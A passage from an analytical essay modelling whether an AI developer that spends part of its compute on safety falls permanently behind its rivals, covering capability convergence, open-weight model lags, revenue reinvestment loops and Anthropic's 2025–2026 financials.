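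To check against real models, Gundlach and colleagues compared the best MMLU-Pro score overall with the best score among models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, using scores and prices from Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard. The gap was widest in 2023–2024 and has since narrowed a great deal.

This is good news for customers, but it is little guide to the position of small developers, because a customer with a fixed budget for running models can use one that somebody else paid to train. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that such a budget pays for a model nine times larger each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model nine times larger takes 81 times the training compute, and better algorithms raise the growth in effective training compute to about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leading models (author's arithmetic). At that rate, the customer can soon afford to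 run the best model on sale. The 227-fold figure is somewhat too high, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts some algorithmic gains twice.

Parameter counts come closer to measuring training compute, but the evidence from them is weaker. Gundlach and colleagues call these data "inconclusive" and say the gap looks constant or even growing. Developers publish parameter counts only for open models, and a small model may have learned from a larger one or seen far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. For models with 7 billion parameters, which were state of the art around 2023, Gundlach and colleagues expect the gap to peak around 2027, so data that end in 2025 could not have shown it closing. The gap in the price data peaked earlier than the training model predicts, so those data don't confirm the model either. The case for eventual convergence in loss rests on the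 scaling law, and observed gaps have so far given it little support.

### Which measures converge

Fogelson and colleagues, including Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, worked out which other measures behave like loss. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers closes in the long run for every pair of exponential growth rates, and "mighty" otherwise. They consider only measures that change smoothly with compute and never fall as compute rises.

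Any such measure with an upper limit is meek. As compute grows, the score rises towards some value M, which may be lower than the official maximum. Both developers' compute grows without bound, so both scores approach M, although the slower developer takes longer, and the difference between them approaches zero.

Measures without an upper limit need a longer argument. The logarithms of the two developers' effective compute are

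t·ln G₁ + ln C0 and t·ln G₂ + ln C0

The difference between the two developers' values of ln C grows every year, but their ratio approaches ln G₂ / ln G₁, which is 1.93 in the example above. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio into a difference, so on an axis of ln ln C the distance between the developers approaches ln 1.93 = 0.66.

The rule for a constant ratio now applies on this axis, so the gap in score closes only if the slope of the measure against ln ln C falls to zero. That means that the measure grows more slowly than ln ln C itself, or

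P(C) / ln ln C → 0

The proof also requires the slope to eventually move in only one direction. Without that condition, a measure could gain a whole point at each of a series of increasingly rare thresholds. Its average growth could be arbitrarily slow, but the gap would return to a full point whenever the faster developer crossed a threshold first.

If the ratio of the developers' compute is constant, they stay a fixed distance apart on the ln C axis, so the boundary is ln C. If the ratio falls exponentially, the boundary becomes ln ln C. This is a much stricter test, because squaring a developer's compute, for example from 10^24 to 10^48 FLOP, adds only 0.69 to ln ln C (author's arithmetic).

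| How the measure grows | Gap at a constant ratio of 0.8 | Gap when the ratio keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a limit (loss, benchmark accuracy) | Closes | Rises, then closes |
| As ln ln C | Closes | Stays fixed |
| As √(ln C) | Closes | Widens |
| As ln C (Epoch Capabilities Index, Elo) | Stays fixed | Widens |
| As a power of C (task horizon) | Widens in hours, fixed as a ratio | Widens in hours and as a ratio |

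No unbounded measure in common use grows as slowly as ln ln C, so in practice a developer whose compute grows more slowly than its rival's will fall further behind on any unbounded measure. If the leading models gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the fixed-budget developer falls another 7 points behind each year. The developer whose compute grows fourfold while its rival's grows fivefold falls another 1.3 points behind each year, whereas a constant penalty would have set it back by about that much only once (author's arithmetic).

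### How long convergence takes

The theorems describe the limit, which can be a long way off. In Fogelson and colleagues' stylised trends for the task horizon, the leading models' horizon doubles every seven months, and a developer with GPT-4's budget follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed from March 2023. Their constants give these gaps in success rate:

| Length of task | Largest gap | Date of largest gap |
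|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 10 points | early 2025 |
| 1 hour | 34 points | late 2026 |
| 4 hours | 47 points | start of 2028 |

(Author's arithmetic.)

The gap on four-hour tasks does not fall below 5 points until 2034. By then, those tasks would no longer be difficult, and customers would presumably care about much longer ones, on which the gap would still be widening.

Fogelson and colleagues also prove that the same measures converge if compute grows as a power of time, such as t², instead of exponentially. However, this slower growth can greatly delay convergence. If the two developers' compute grew as t^1.37 and t^2.64, rather than 3.92^t and 14^t, the gap would take about 22,000 years to reach the size it reaches after 10 years of exponential growth (author's arithmetic).

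Some rewards depend only on rank. If a government awards a contract to the best model, the leading developer wins it however small its lead, and convergence in scores doesn't help the others. Fogelson and colleagues leave such rewards out of their framework because each depends on several developers' capabilities at once. In practice, chance softens the effect of rank. If a slightly weaker model sometimes wins, a developer's expected reward depends on its win rate, which changes smoothly with the capability gap.

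Both papers also assume that better algorithms reach everyone. Fogelson and colleagues reply that convergence still holds in the long run provided shared progress doesn't stop altogether, which is correct but not very reassuring. If the fixed-budget developer gets cheaper hardware but none of the new algorithms, the loss difference peaks after almost six years at 0.55 nats instead of 0.20, then halves only every 13 years (author's arithmetic).

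A delay is much less harmful than permanent secrecy. If every algorithmic improvement reaches the safety-spending developer six months late, its effective compute is lower by a constant factor of 2.8^0.5, or 1.67. Combined with a 20 percent penalty, this gives a constant ratio of 0.48. The lag rises from 31 days to 102 (author's arithmetic). So leaks, publications and staff who change jobs can keep the gap from widening on the index, even if they spread improvements slowly.

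### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers mostly have less compute than the leading closed companies, so they are the nearest thing to a natural experiment. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index, between January 2023 and October 2025, and by an average of four months and 8 points (90 percent interval 7 to 11) between January and May 2026.

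For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of statistical resamplings of the benchmark scores. This rule is generous to open models and gives a lag of four months. The lag rises to six months when Epoch AI requires the open model's estimated score to be higher. At 15 points a year, a gap of 8 points also corresponds to about six months (author's arithmetic), so six months is probably the better figure to compare with the lags calculated here.

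Other measurements vary widely:

- The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, level with closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. The tests, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes them, were specific cyber tasks and simulated networks.
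- CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on benchmarks from five domains.
- *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 forum post, uses 17 benchmarks and measures how long after a closed model an open one first crossed each score threshold. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

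The same open-weight model can lag closed models by different amounts on different tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months old by then.

The difference between public and private benchmarks probably means that open developers train more directly for the public tests. According to the forum post, the gap on real work is probably larger still. Epoch AI notes that closed companies hold back some of their best models, which also makes the measured lag too short. However, testers often run open models through outside companies to keep private questions secret, and faulty installations there can lower the models' scores and make the gap look too large.

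### Whether a steady lag means a steady compute ratio

A lag that grows from three months to four looks like the baseline case, in which a constant compute ratio gives a constant lag. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a compute ratio of 0.41 and a six-month lag to 0.26 (author's arithmetic). Both ratios are far larger handicaps than a 20 percent penalty.

But the lag has not been very steady. The forum post finds that it was shortest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since, while AISI finds that it has narrowed on cyber tasks. Earlier, the lag was longer on at least one test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (Ihle, 2025) reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Epoch AI's average hides these changes. It also tracks whichever open model is best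 at the time, and the lead has passed between companies, so open models as a group can keep pace even if each company falls behind.

There is also little sign that the compute ratio was constant. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 a year later. Compute rose by about a quarter and the index score by 13 points, almost as much as the leading models gain in a year. If the leaders' compute grew fivefold over that year, the ratio of DeepSeek's compute to theirs fell by three quarters (author's arithmetic). Much of the gain in score probably came from training the model to reason, which also makes it use more compute when it answers.

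A comparison across companies suggests the same thing. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 1.8 points lower, which makes the actual lag about seven months. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about one eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, for which the lag formula predicts a lag of eleven months. To account for the difference between the predicted and actual lags, Moonshot would have needed to get about 2.3 times as much out of each operation (author's arithmetic). Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and an error in that estimate could explain the whole difference.

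Distillation could also explain it. A developer that trains its model on the output of a stronger one can skip much of the work its rival has done. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai, which makes GLM, did not respond to Axios. If copying takes about four months, a developer that depends on it can't overtake the leader, but will stay about four months behind whatever the ratio of their compute.

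The open-weight record is therefore weak evidence for the fixed-gap result. But it counts against the fixed-budget model as a description of these developers, since under that model their lag would have grown by almost six months every year. It also shows that a developer with much less compute can stay within a year of the leaders, at least while it can learn from them.

### How much of the lead comes from compute

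On MMLU-Pro, Mertens and colleagues find that ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, after controlling for release date and developer. If the safety-spending developer has 0.8 times its rival's compute, its log-odds are 0.076 lower, so it scores 1.9 percentage points below a rival that scores 50 percent. Compute has a weaker effect among the larger models of major developers, where the gap falls to 1.1 points (author's arithmetic).

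They also compare the best early model in their data, Llama 2 70B, with the best late one, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, or 2.5 in log-odds. More compute contributed 2.9, enough to explain the whole improvement by itself. Shared progress added 0.7 and differences between the companies added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency took away 1.3.

The pattern reverses at the bottom of the range. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold, and companies' own methods contributed about as much to this drop as shared methods did. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. A small developer with clever methods can therefore reach last year's level with little compute, which is consistent with the record of open-weight models, but will find it much harder to reach the top of the range.

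The figures for the top models are less certain because they rely on outside estimates for closed models. The estimate for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is eight times what Epoch AI gives for the later Grok 4 (author's arithmetic). Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the disputed estimates and still found scale to be the largest factor. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. With ten of them included, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on scale. Since almost all leading models are now reasoning models, the 80 to 90 percent that Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute may be too high.

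### Why the leader may gain even if the gap closes

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper compute and better algorithms. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the largest spender can reach a higher level than before, so it still gets each new capability first.

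This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, but the two groups disagree mostly about what to measure. Pilz and colleagues do not fit a curve, and they accept that a ceiling on performance lets others catch up. For example, recognisers of handwritten digits were already 99 percent accurate in the early 2000s and had little left to gain. Their claim about who comes first concerns the time lag, which in the fixed-budget model grows even as the difference in loss shrinks.

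Being first can be very profitable for reasons unrelated to the size of the gap. If a capability appears suddenly at some level of performance, the leader has a monopoly on it until others reach that level. Meanwhile, it can build its model into products that customers find hard to leave, or grow large enough to undercut later entrants. A small edge is also very profitable in direct contests such as trading and litigation. Even when two models are equally good, the developer with more compute can run more copies of its model.

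Secrecy adds to larger developers' advantage. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect new methods to spread mainly through leaks, job changes and independent rediscovery. Several large companies also design their own chips, which others can't always rent as cheaply.

Dangerous capabilities also tend to appear first in the models of the companies that spend the most, which is why Pilz and colleagues want those companies to test their models carefully. A developer that uses a fifth of its compute for such tests and lags its rival by 30 days would usually be studying dangerous capabilities that the rival had already built, and perhaps released. Comparing the two developers' losses doesn't show this disadvantage.

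## What happens when revenue is reinvested in compute

The comparisons so far take the growth of each developer's compute as given. But if a slightly weaker model earns less, the developer that sells it can buy fewer chips. The next year it is held back both by the compute it gives to safety and by the compute it couldn't afford, so its model falls further behind and it earns less again. The ratio between the two developers' compute may eventually settle or may keep growing, depending on how strongly revenue responds to compute.

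The revenue elasticity, β, is the percentage by which a developer's revenue rises, relative to its rival's, when its usable compute rises by 1 percent relative to the rival's. A developer with 20 percent less usable compute than its rival earns about 11 percent less revenue at β = 0.5, 20 percent less at β = 1, and 36 percent less at β = 2 (author's arithmetic).

### The reinvestment equation

Let K be a developer's total compute, so that its usable compute is (1 − τ)·K. Suppose that revenue is proportional to usable compute raised to the power β, and that the developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on new chips. Then

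K′ = k·((1 − τ)·K)^β

where K′ is the compute added per year, and k combines what customers pay, the share of revenue that goes to chips and the price of chips. The rival follows the same equation with τ = 0. Both start with the same K.

**β below 1.** The solution is

K^(1−β) = K0^(1−β) + (1 − β)·k·(1 − τ)^β·t

After a long time the starting amount K0 hardly matters, and the ratio of the two developers' total compute approaches (1 − τ)^(β/(1−β)).

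The exponent comes from adding up the rounds of the loop. The penalty first multiplies relative revenue by 0.8^β. Total compute eventually falls by the same factor, which multiplies revenue by a further 0.8^(β²), and so on. The sum β + β² + β³ + … converges to β/(1 − β) as long as β is below 1.

| β | β/(1 − β) | Final ratio of total compute | Final ratio of usable compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
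| 0.8 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

(Author's arithmetic, with τ = 0.2.)

So the gap has a limit, but the limit can be far larger than the original penalty. At β = 0.9, a developer that gives up a fifth of its compute eventually has about a ninth of its rival's usable compute. The gap approaches this limit slowly. If the rival's compute is initially growing at a tripling rate, the developer's total compute after five years is still 0.64 times its rival's for β = 0.8 and 0.51 times for β = 0.9 (author's arithmetic).

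When β equals 1, each developer grows exponentially, but the safety-spending developer's continuous growth rate is 20 percent lower, so the ratio of its total compute to its rival's is e^(−τkt). If the rival's compute triples every year, this ratio is 3^(−0.2t), which is 0.80 after one year, one third after five and one ninth after ten (author's arithmetic), and it approaches zero over time. The five-year figure is almost the same as 0.8^5, the compounding answer that was wrong in the baseline case.

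When β is above 1, the larger developer grows faster in percentage terms because it is larger, and the ratio falls at an increasing rate. With β = 1.2 and the same initial growth, the ratio is 0.73 after one year, 0.43 after two and 0.15 after three. In the model, the rival's compute becomes infinite after 4.6 years and the safety-spending developer's after 5.9 (author's arithmetic). Infinite compute is impossible, so these dates only mark where the model stops applying. By the end of year four the rival would need 38,000 times its original compute, and it would probably run out of chips, electricity or customers' money well before reaching that level.

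The same mathematics appears in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay on economic growth after AI can do most human work. When countries grow at the same exponential rate, their relative sizes never change. The essay contrasts this with growth of the form Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k·Y0·t), which is what the reinvestment equation gives for β = 2 and no penalty. With this kind of growth, the largest economy pulls away from the others even though all of them follow the same rule. Forethought finds fairly convincing the objection that lagging countries can copy technology the leader had to discover, much as AI developers can train on a stronger model's output.

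Chips also wear out or become obsolete. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) has a capital equation of the same form but subtracts depreciation and an operating and compliance cost that rises with capability. Depreciation doesn't change the final ratio when β is below 1. At β = 1, the ratio falls faster because both developers have to buy more chips to achieve the same growth. If a quarter of all chips drop out each year and the rival still triples its compute annually, the ratio after five years is one quarter instead of one third. When β is above 1, depreciation creates a minimum size below which a developer shrinks because it can't earn enough to replace its chips. At β = 1.2, a 20 percent penalty makes that minimum 3.8 times larger (author's arithmetic).

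### A growing market doesn't settle the question

With β below 1, the equation produces growth that slows down over time, whereas real developers' compute has grown exponentially. It would be easy to conclude that β must be at least 1. But the market may simply be growing for everyone, as more businesses learn to use AI and existing customers find new uses. Let demand grow at a continuous rate g for both developers:

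K′ = k·e^(gt)·((1 − τ)·K)^β

The new factor multiplies both developers' revenue equally, so for β below 1 the ratio of total compute still approaches (1 − τ)^(β/(1−β)). Both developers' compute now grows exponentially, at a long-run rate of g/(1 − β). With β = 0.8, demand growth of 25 percent a year is enough to triple compute every year (author's arithmetic). The ratio of the safety-spending developer's total compute to its rival's would still settle at 0.41.

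β is hard to estimate from one company's history because, on the long-run path, revenue grows exactly as fast as compute whatever the value of β. A log-log chart of the company's revenue against its compute would have a slope of 1, which a reader might mistake for β = 1 even if the true value were 0.5. Estimating β requires comparing the revenue of developers with different amounts of compute at the same date.

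### Two developers dividing one market

Suppose next that the developers compete for the same customers, and that each one's share of the market is proportional to its usable compute raised to the power β. Let r be the ratio of the safety-spending developer's total compute to its rival's, and let v be the rival's continuous growth rate. Then

r′/r = v·[(1 − τ)^β·r^(β−1) − 1]

The size of the market affects only v. It changes how fast r moves but not where it goes, which depends on the bracket.

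When β is below 1, the bracket is zero at r = (1 − τ)^(β/(1−β)), the same limit as before, and r moves toward that value from either side. At β = 1 the bracket is −τ whatever the ratio, so r falls for as long as the rival grows. When β is above 1, the bracket is zero only at a value of r greater than 1. With β = 1.2, a developer with a 20 percent penalty would have to start with 3.8 times its rival's total compute to hold its position (author's arithmetic). The threshold elasticity is therefore still 1 when developers divide a market, but it is the elasticity of relative revenue.

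The table gives the ratio of total compute if the rival's compute triples every year.

| β | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0 |

(Author's arithmetic, with τ = 0.2.)

Nothing becomes infinite here, because the two developers together can't earn more than the whole market. At β = 1.2, the safety-spending developer's market share shrinks towards zero, its compute almost stops growing, and the ratio eventually falls by two thirds a year.

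The first column hardly depends on β, so after a year nobody could distinguish a developer that will end up with 80 percent of its rival's compute from one that will end up with 13 percent. The developer can undo the damage only if β is below the threshold. If it gives up its safety spending after five years, then at β = 0.8 the ratio of its compute to its rival's recovers from 0.56 to 0.83 by year ten and continues towards 1. At β = 1 the ratio stays at one third. At β = 1.2 it keeps falling, from 0.15 to about 0.01, because by then the developer's smaller size is enough to make it fall further behind (author's arithmetic).

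Under competition, the response of a developer's own revenue to compute also understates β. If the developer adds 1 percent to its usable compute while its rival's stays the same, its revenue rises by β·(1 − s) percent, where s is its market share. With equal shares that is half of β, so a developer whose revenue rises by 0.5 percent for each extra 1 percent of compute is already at the threshold of β = 1 (author's arithmetic). *Power Couple?* (2026), a model of AI growth and renewable energy, likewise finds that competition can make each developer's revenue less responsive to its capability. This weakens the incentive to expand, but it doesn't protect the weaker developer, because the revenue it doesn't earn goes to its rival.

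### What could make β large

β combines two steps: how much capability rises with compute, and how much revenue rises with capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of feedback loops in AI progress, multiply the elasticities along a loop in this way. In their model, more capability brings in more revenue, which pays for more training compute, which raises capability again. The loop can sustain an acceleration by itself if the product exceeds 1. They note that the model applies to a single AI company as well as to a whole economy.

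If revenue were proportional to the task horizon, β would equal the horizon exponent of 0.454, and the safety-spending developer's total compute would settle at 0.83 of its rival's. For β to reach 1, revenue would have to rise by 2.2 percent for each 1 percent increase in the horizon. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a 20 percent penalty lowers a developer's score by about 1.2 points, so β would be 1 if trailing by 1.2 points reduced its sales by a fifth (author's arithmetic).

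Customers might be that sensitive if switching were easy. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike warned that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive for models that customers reach through an API, which lets their software call the model. The turnover of models lends this some support. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied business use of language models through Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one connection. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually held first place for a few months. The ten most used models in December 2025 together had a fifth of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier.

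The weaker developer probably couldn't make up the difference by cutting its price. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one, so a 10 percent price cut would increase usage by slightly more than 10 percent and leave revenue roughly unchanged. The developer would also need more compute to serve the extra usage. The estimate is preliminary and comes from companies that sell access to the same model at different prices. Buyers might respond differently to models that differ in quality.

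Fixed costs can raise β even if customers are not very sensitive. Training a model costs the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a developer with more sales spends less on training per sale. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that developers must spend this money before they know the model's commercial value, and argues that high development costs favour concentration. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an annual review of research on AI risks, estimates that the compute for each of today's largest training runs costs about $500 million, and expects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

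Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 and spends 50 of it on costs that don't depend on sales. If revenue falls by 10 percent, the money left for new chips falls from 50 to 40, or by 20 percent. A β of 0.6 for revenue then acts like 1.2 for compute (author's arithmetic). This doubling lasts only if fixed costs grow as fast as revenue. Otherwise they take up a shrinking share of the budget, and the elasticity for compute falls back towards 0.6.

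In the model of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, a more capable system also brings in more business, which generates data that improve the system. This feedback loop adds to the one that runs through training compute, so a developer below the threshold on compute alone could be above it once data are included.

### What could keep β small

Many customers don't need the best model. According to Demirer and colleagues, programmers mostly use models close to the frontier, but much weaker ones dominate translation and role-play. Even at the 90th percentile of usage, the models were well below the highest intelligence available. A developer with a slightly weaker model loses little revenue from customers who don't need the best one.

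Customers also don't treat models of equal intelligence as interchangeable. Open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones with the same intelligence score, yet they never reached 30 percent of usage on OpenRouter. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet line mostly took business from earlier Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies. More than half of the firms on Azure used a single model in any given month, and most of the others gave over 90 percent of their usage to one.

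Prices also rise only moderately with quality. In the same study, each extra point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks, is associated with a 3.9 percent higher price. The typical new model gained roughly 10 points a year, so a developer 30 days behind would score about 0.8 points lower and its price would be about 3 percent lower. That corresponds to a β of only 0.14 (author's arithmetic). For β to be near 1, most of the lost revenue would have to come from selling fewer tokens. This estimate is rough because the regression doesn't show that intelligence causes the higher price.

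These data make a β above 1 look less likely than the argument about easy switching suggests, but they fall far short of measuring β. They cover one marketplace and one cloud company up to 2025, and they exclude consumer subscriptions and the developers' compute.

Outside funding weakens the link between revenue and compute. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how cloud companies invest in AI developers, which then spend much of the money on those companies' computing services. Suppose β is 1.2, but half of the rival's chip budget comes from investors who give the safety-spending developer the same amount. The ratio of total compute then settles at 0.79 instead of falling without limit (author's arithmetic). But investors may favor the leading company, which would raise β. Forethought suggests that a leader's superior demonstrations could attract enough investment for it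 to buy most of the world's AI chips.

Delays in chip delivery slow the divergence without moving the threshold. If a year passes between earning the money and running the chips, and the rival still triples every year, the ratio at β = 1 falls by about 11 percent a year instead of 20 (author's arithmetic). Rationing does lower β, because a developer with a fixed quota from chip makers can't turn extra revenue into more compute.

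β is unlikely to stay constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues warn that a loop can be strong enough to accelerate growth for a while and then weaken as other limits take over. If β were 1.2 for three years and 0.8 afterwards, the ratio of total compute would drop to 0.37 and then rise slowly to 0.41, the limit for 0.8 (author's arithmetic). A few years above the threshold would do no permanent damage, provided that the safety-spending developer survived them.

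### Older theories of growth and lock-in

Economists have studied versions of this problem since at least 1931, when Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. This is now called Gibrat's law. The reinvestment equation has this property when β = 1 and there is no penalty. Small firms grow faster in percentage terms than large ones if β is below 1, and more slowly if it is above 1.

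Under Gibrat's law, firms that start out equal become unequal through luck alone, because one good year raises the base for all later growth. A compute penalty adds a steady disadvantage. This disadvantage may be hard to see for years because of luck, but it grows in proportion to time, while the typical effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. Suppose luck moves each developer's compute up or down by about 30 percent in a typical year. With β = 1 and tripling growth, the safety-spending developer still has a 30 percent chance of having more total compute than its rival after one year, a 12 percent chance after five years and a 1 percent chance after twenty (author's arithmetic, with an invented amount of luck).

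For β above 1, the closest precedent is the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Arthur showed that when technologies improve as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one of them even if it isn't the best. He had set out the mechanism in an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two technologies compete, and half of the adopters naturally prefer one while half prefer the other. Adopters arrive in random order and make one permanent choice. Each adoption makes that technology more attractive to later adopters. Once one technology is far enough ahead, even people who would naturally prefer the other choose it, so its lead can only grow.

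If everyone switches once a technology is ten adopters ahead, lock-in takes 100 choices on average, and either technology may win. Under these increasing returns, even a small compute penalty would seriously reduce a developer's chance of winning. If natural preferences split five to four in the rival's favour, in line with the ratio of 0.8, the safety-spending developer would still win about 10 percent of the time (author's arithmetic).

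Arthur also explained why lock-in is hard to reverse. A subsidy to the losing technology has no effect once it is smaller than the gap in attractiveness between the two technologies. Similarly, giving up safety spending after five years doesn't rescue the developer at β = 1.2. But Arthur found that the technologies can share the market if the gains from adoption eventually level off, which is similar to β falling below 1.

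Customers can switch AI models, which is an important difference from Arthur's model. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led on OpenRouter at some point in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, which is hard to reconcile with strong lock-in. But it may be too early to tell, because lock-in through compute works more slowly than lock-in through habit. In the first full round of the loop, a developer would have to lose sales, then buy fewer chips, then train a weaker model.

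### What a falling compute ratio does to capability

The compute of a developer in this loop grows more slowly than its rival's, and the convergence theorems of Fogelson and colleagues cover this case. The next table converts the compute ratios into capability. The rival starts with 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, its physical compute triples every year, and better algorithms add another factor of three for both developers. The loss difference starts at 0.0072 nats in every row.

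| β | Loss difference after 5 years | After 10 years | Task-horizon shortfall after 10 years | Time lag after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0.0013 | 0.0002 | 10% | 1 month |
| 0.5 | 0.0026 | 0.0005 | 18% | 2 months |
| 0.8 | 0.0049 | 0.0011 | 37% | 6 months |
| 1.0 | 0.0084 | 0.0031 | 67% | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.0147 | 0.0091 | 92% | 30 months |

(Author's arithmetic, with α = 0.155 and a horizon exponent of 0.454.)

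At β = 1, the difference in loss rises to about 0.0112 nats after two years, then falls to less than half its initial value by year ten. Over those ten years, the shortfall in task horizon grows from 10 to 67 percent. Even at β = 1.2, the loss difference eventually disappears, because shared algorithms keep improving the safety-spending developer's model after its compute has almost stopped growing. If its rival kept those algorithms secret, the difference would persist.

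The gap grows much faster in hours than in percentage terms. If the rival's horizon starts at 16 hours, the other developer starts 1.5 hours behind. After five years at β = 1, it is about 1,060 hours behind (author's arithmetic).

β also depends on which of these measures customers pay for. If they pay for reliability on a fixed set of tasks, both models eventually become almost perfectly reliable, and a lead in compute brings in little extra revenue. β then falls towards zero, and the safety-spending developer's total compute recovers towards its rival's. Fogelson and colleagues similarly say that the gap in compute may shrink if revenue from scaling has an upper bound. If customers instead pay for ever longer tasks, nothing pushes β down, and the developer that falls behind in compute also falls behind on the measure that determines its revenue.

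## Revenue and compute at Anthropic and OpenAI

Whether the safety-spending developer's compute ratio settles or keeps falling depends mainly on whether β is below or above 1. Company accounts are the obvious place to look for β. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results in an amendment a week later.

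Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14.0× |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3× |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9× |

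(The last row is the outlet's estimate, and free access to Claude makes up the rest of the compute. Growth is the author's arithmetic.)

The simplest estimate of the elasticity is the logarithm of revenue growth divided by the logarithm of compute growth, or ln 14.0 / ln 3.84 ≈ 2.0 (author's arithmetic). So each extra 1 percent of compute came with about 2 percent more revenue. A β of 2 would be far above the threshold.

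But the estimate depends on which compute it includes. It is 3.1 for only the compute that serves customers and 1.7 for only training, research and internal use (author's arithmetic). It also depends heavily on the dates used.

### The third quarter

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion from July to September. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* gives compute spending of $18.81 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting first-half spending leaves about $9.9 billion for the third quarter.

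| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $0.68 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.05 | 2.9 | $0.70 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 3.40 | $1.39 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 5.55 | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 |

(Partly the author's arithmetic, from reported totals, ratios and growth rates.)

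From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, compute spending rose 78 percent and revenue only 47 percent. The same calculation gives an elasticity of 0.67, well below the threshold. It gives 1.8 for the previous quarter and more than 5 for the one before that (author's arithmetic). These estimates vary too much over nine months to reflect a real property of the market.

Part of the drop comes from measuring compute in dollars. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the short-notice compute cost twice as much per operation, and Anthropic used none in the second quarter, the amount of compute rose by only a third and the elasticity was 1.4 (author's arithmetic). Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also took about $600 million off revenue growth between the two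 quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

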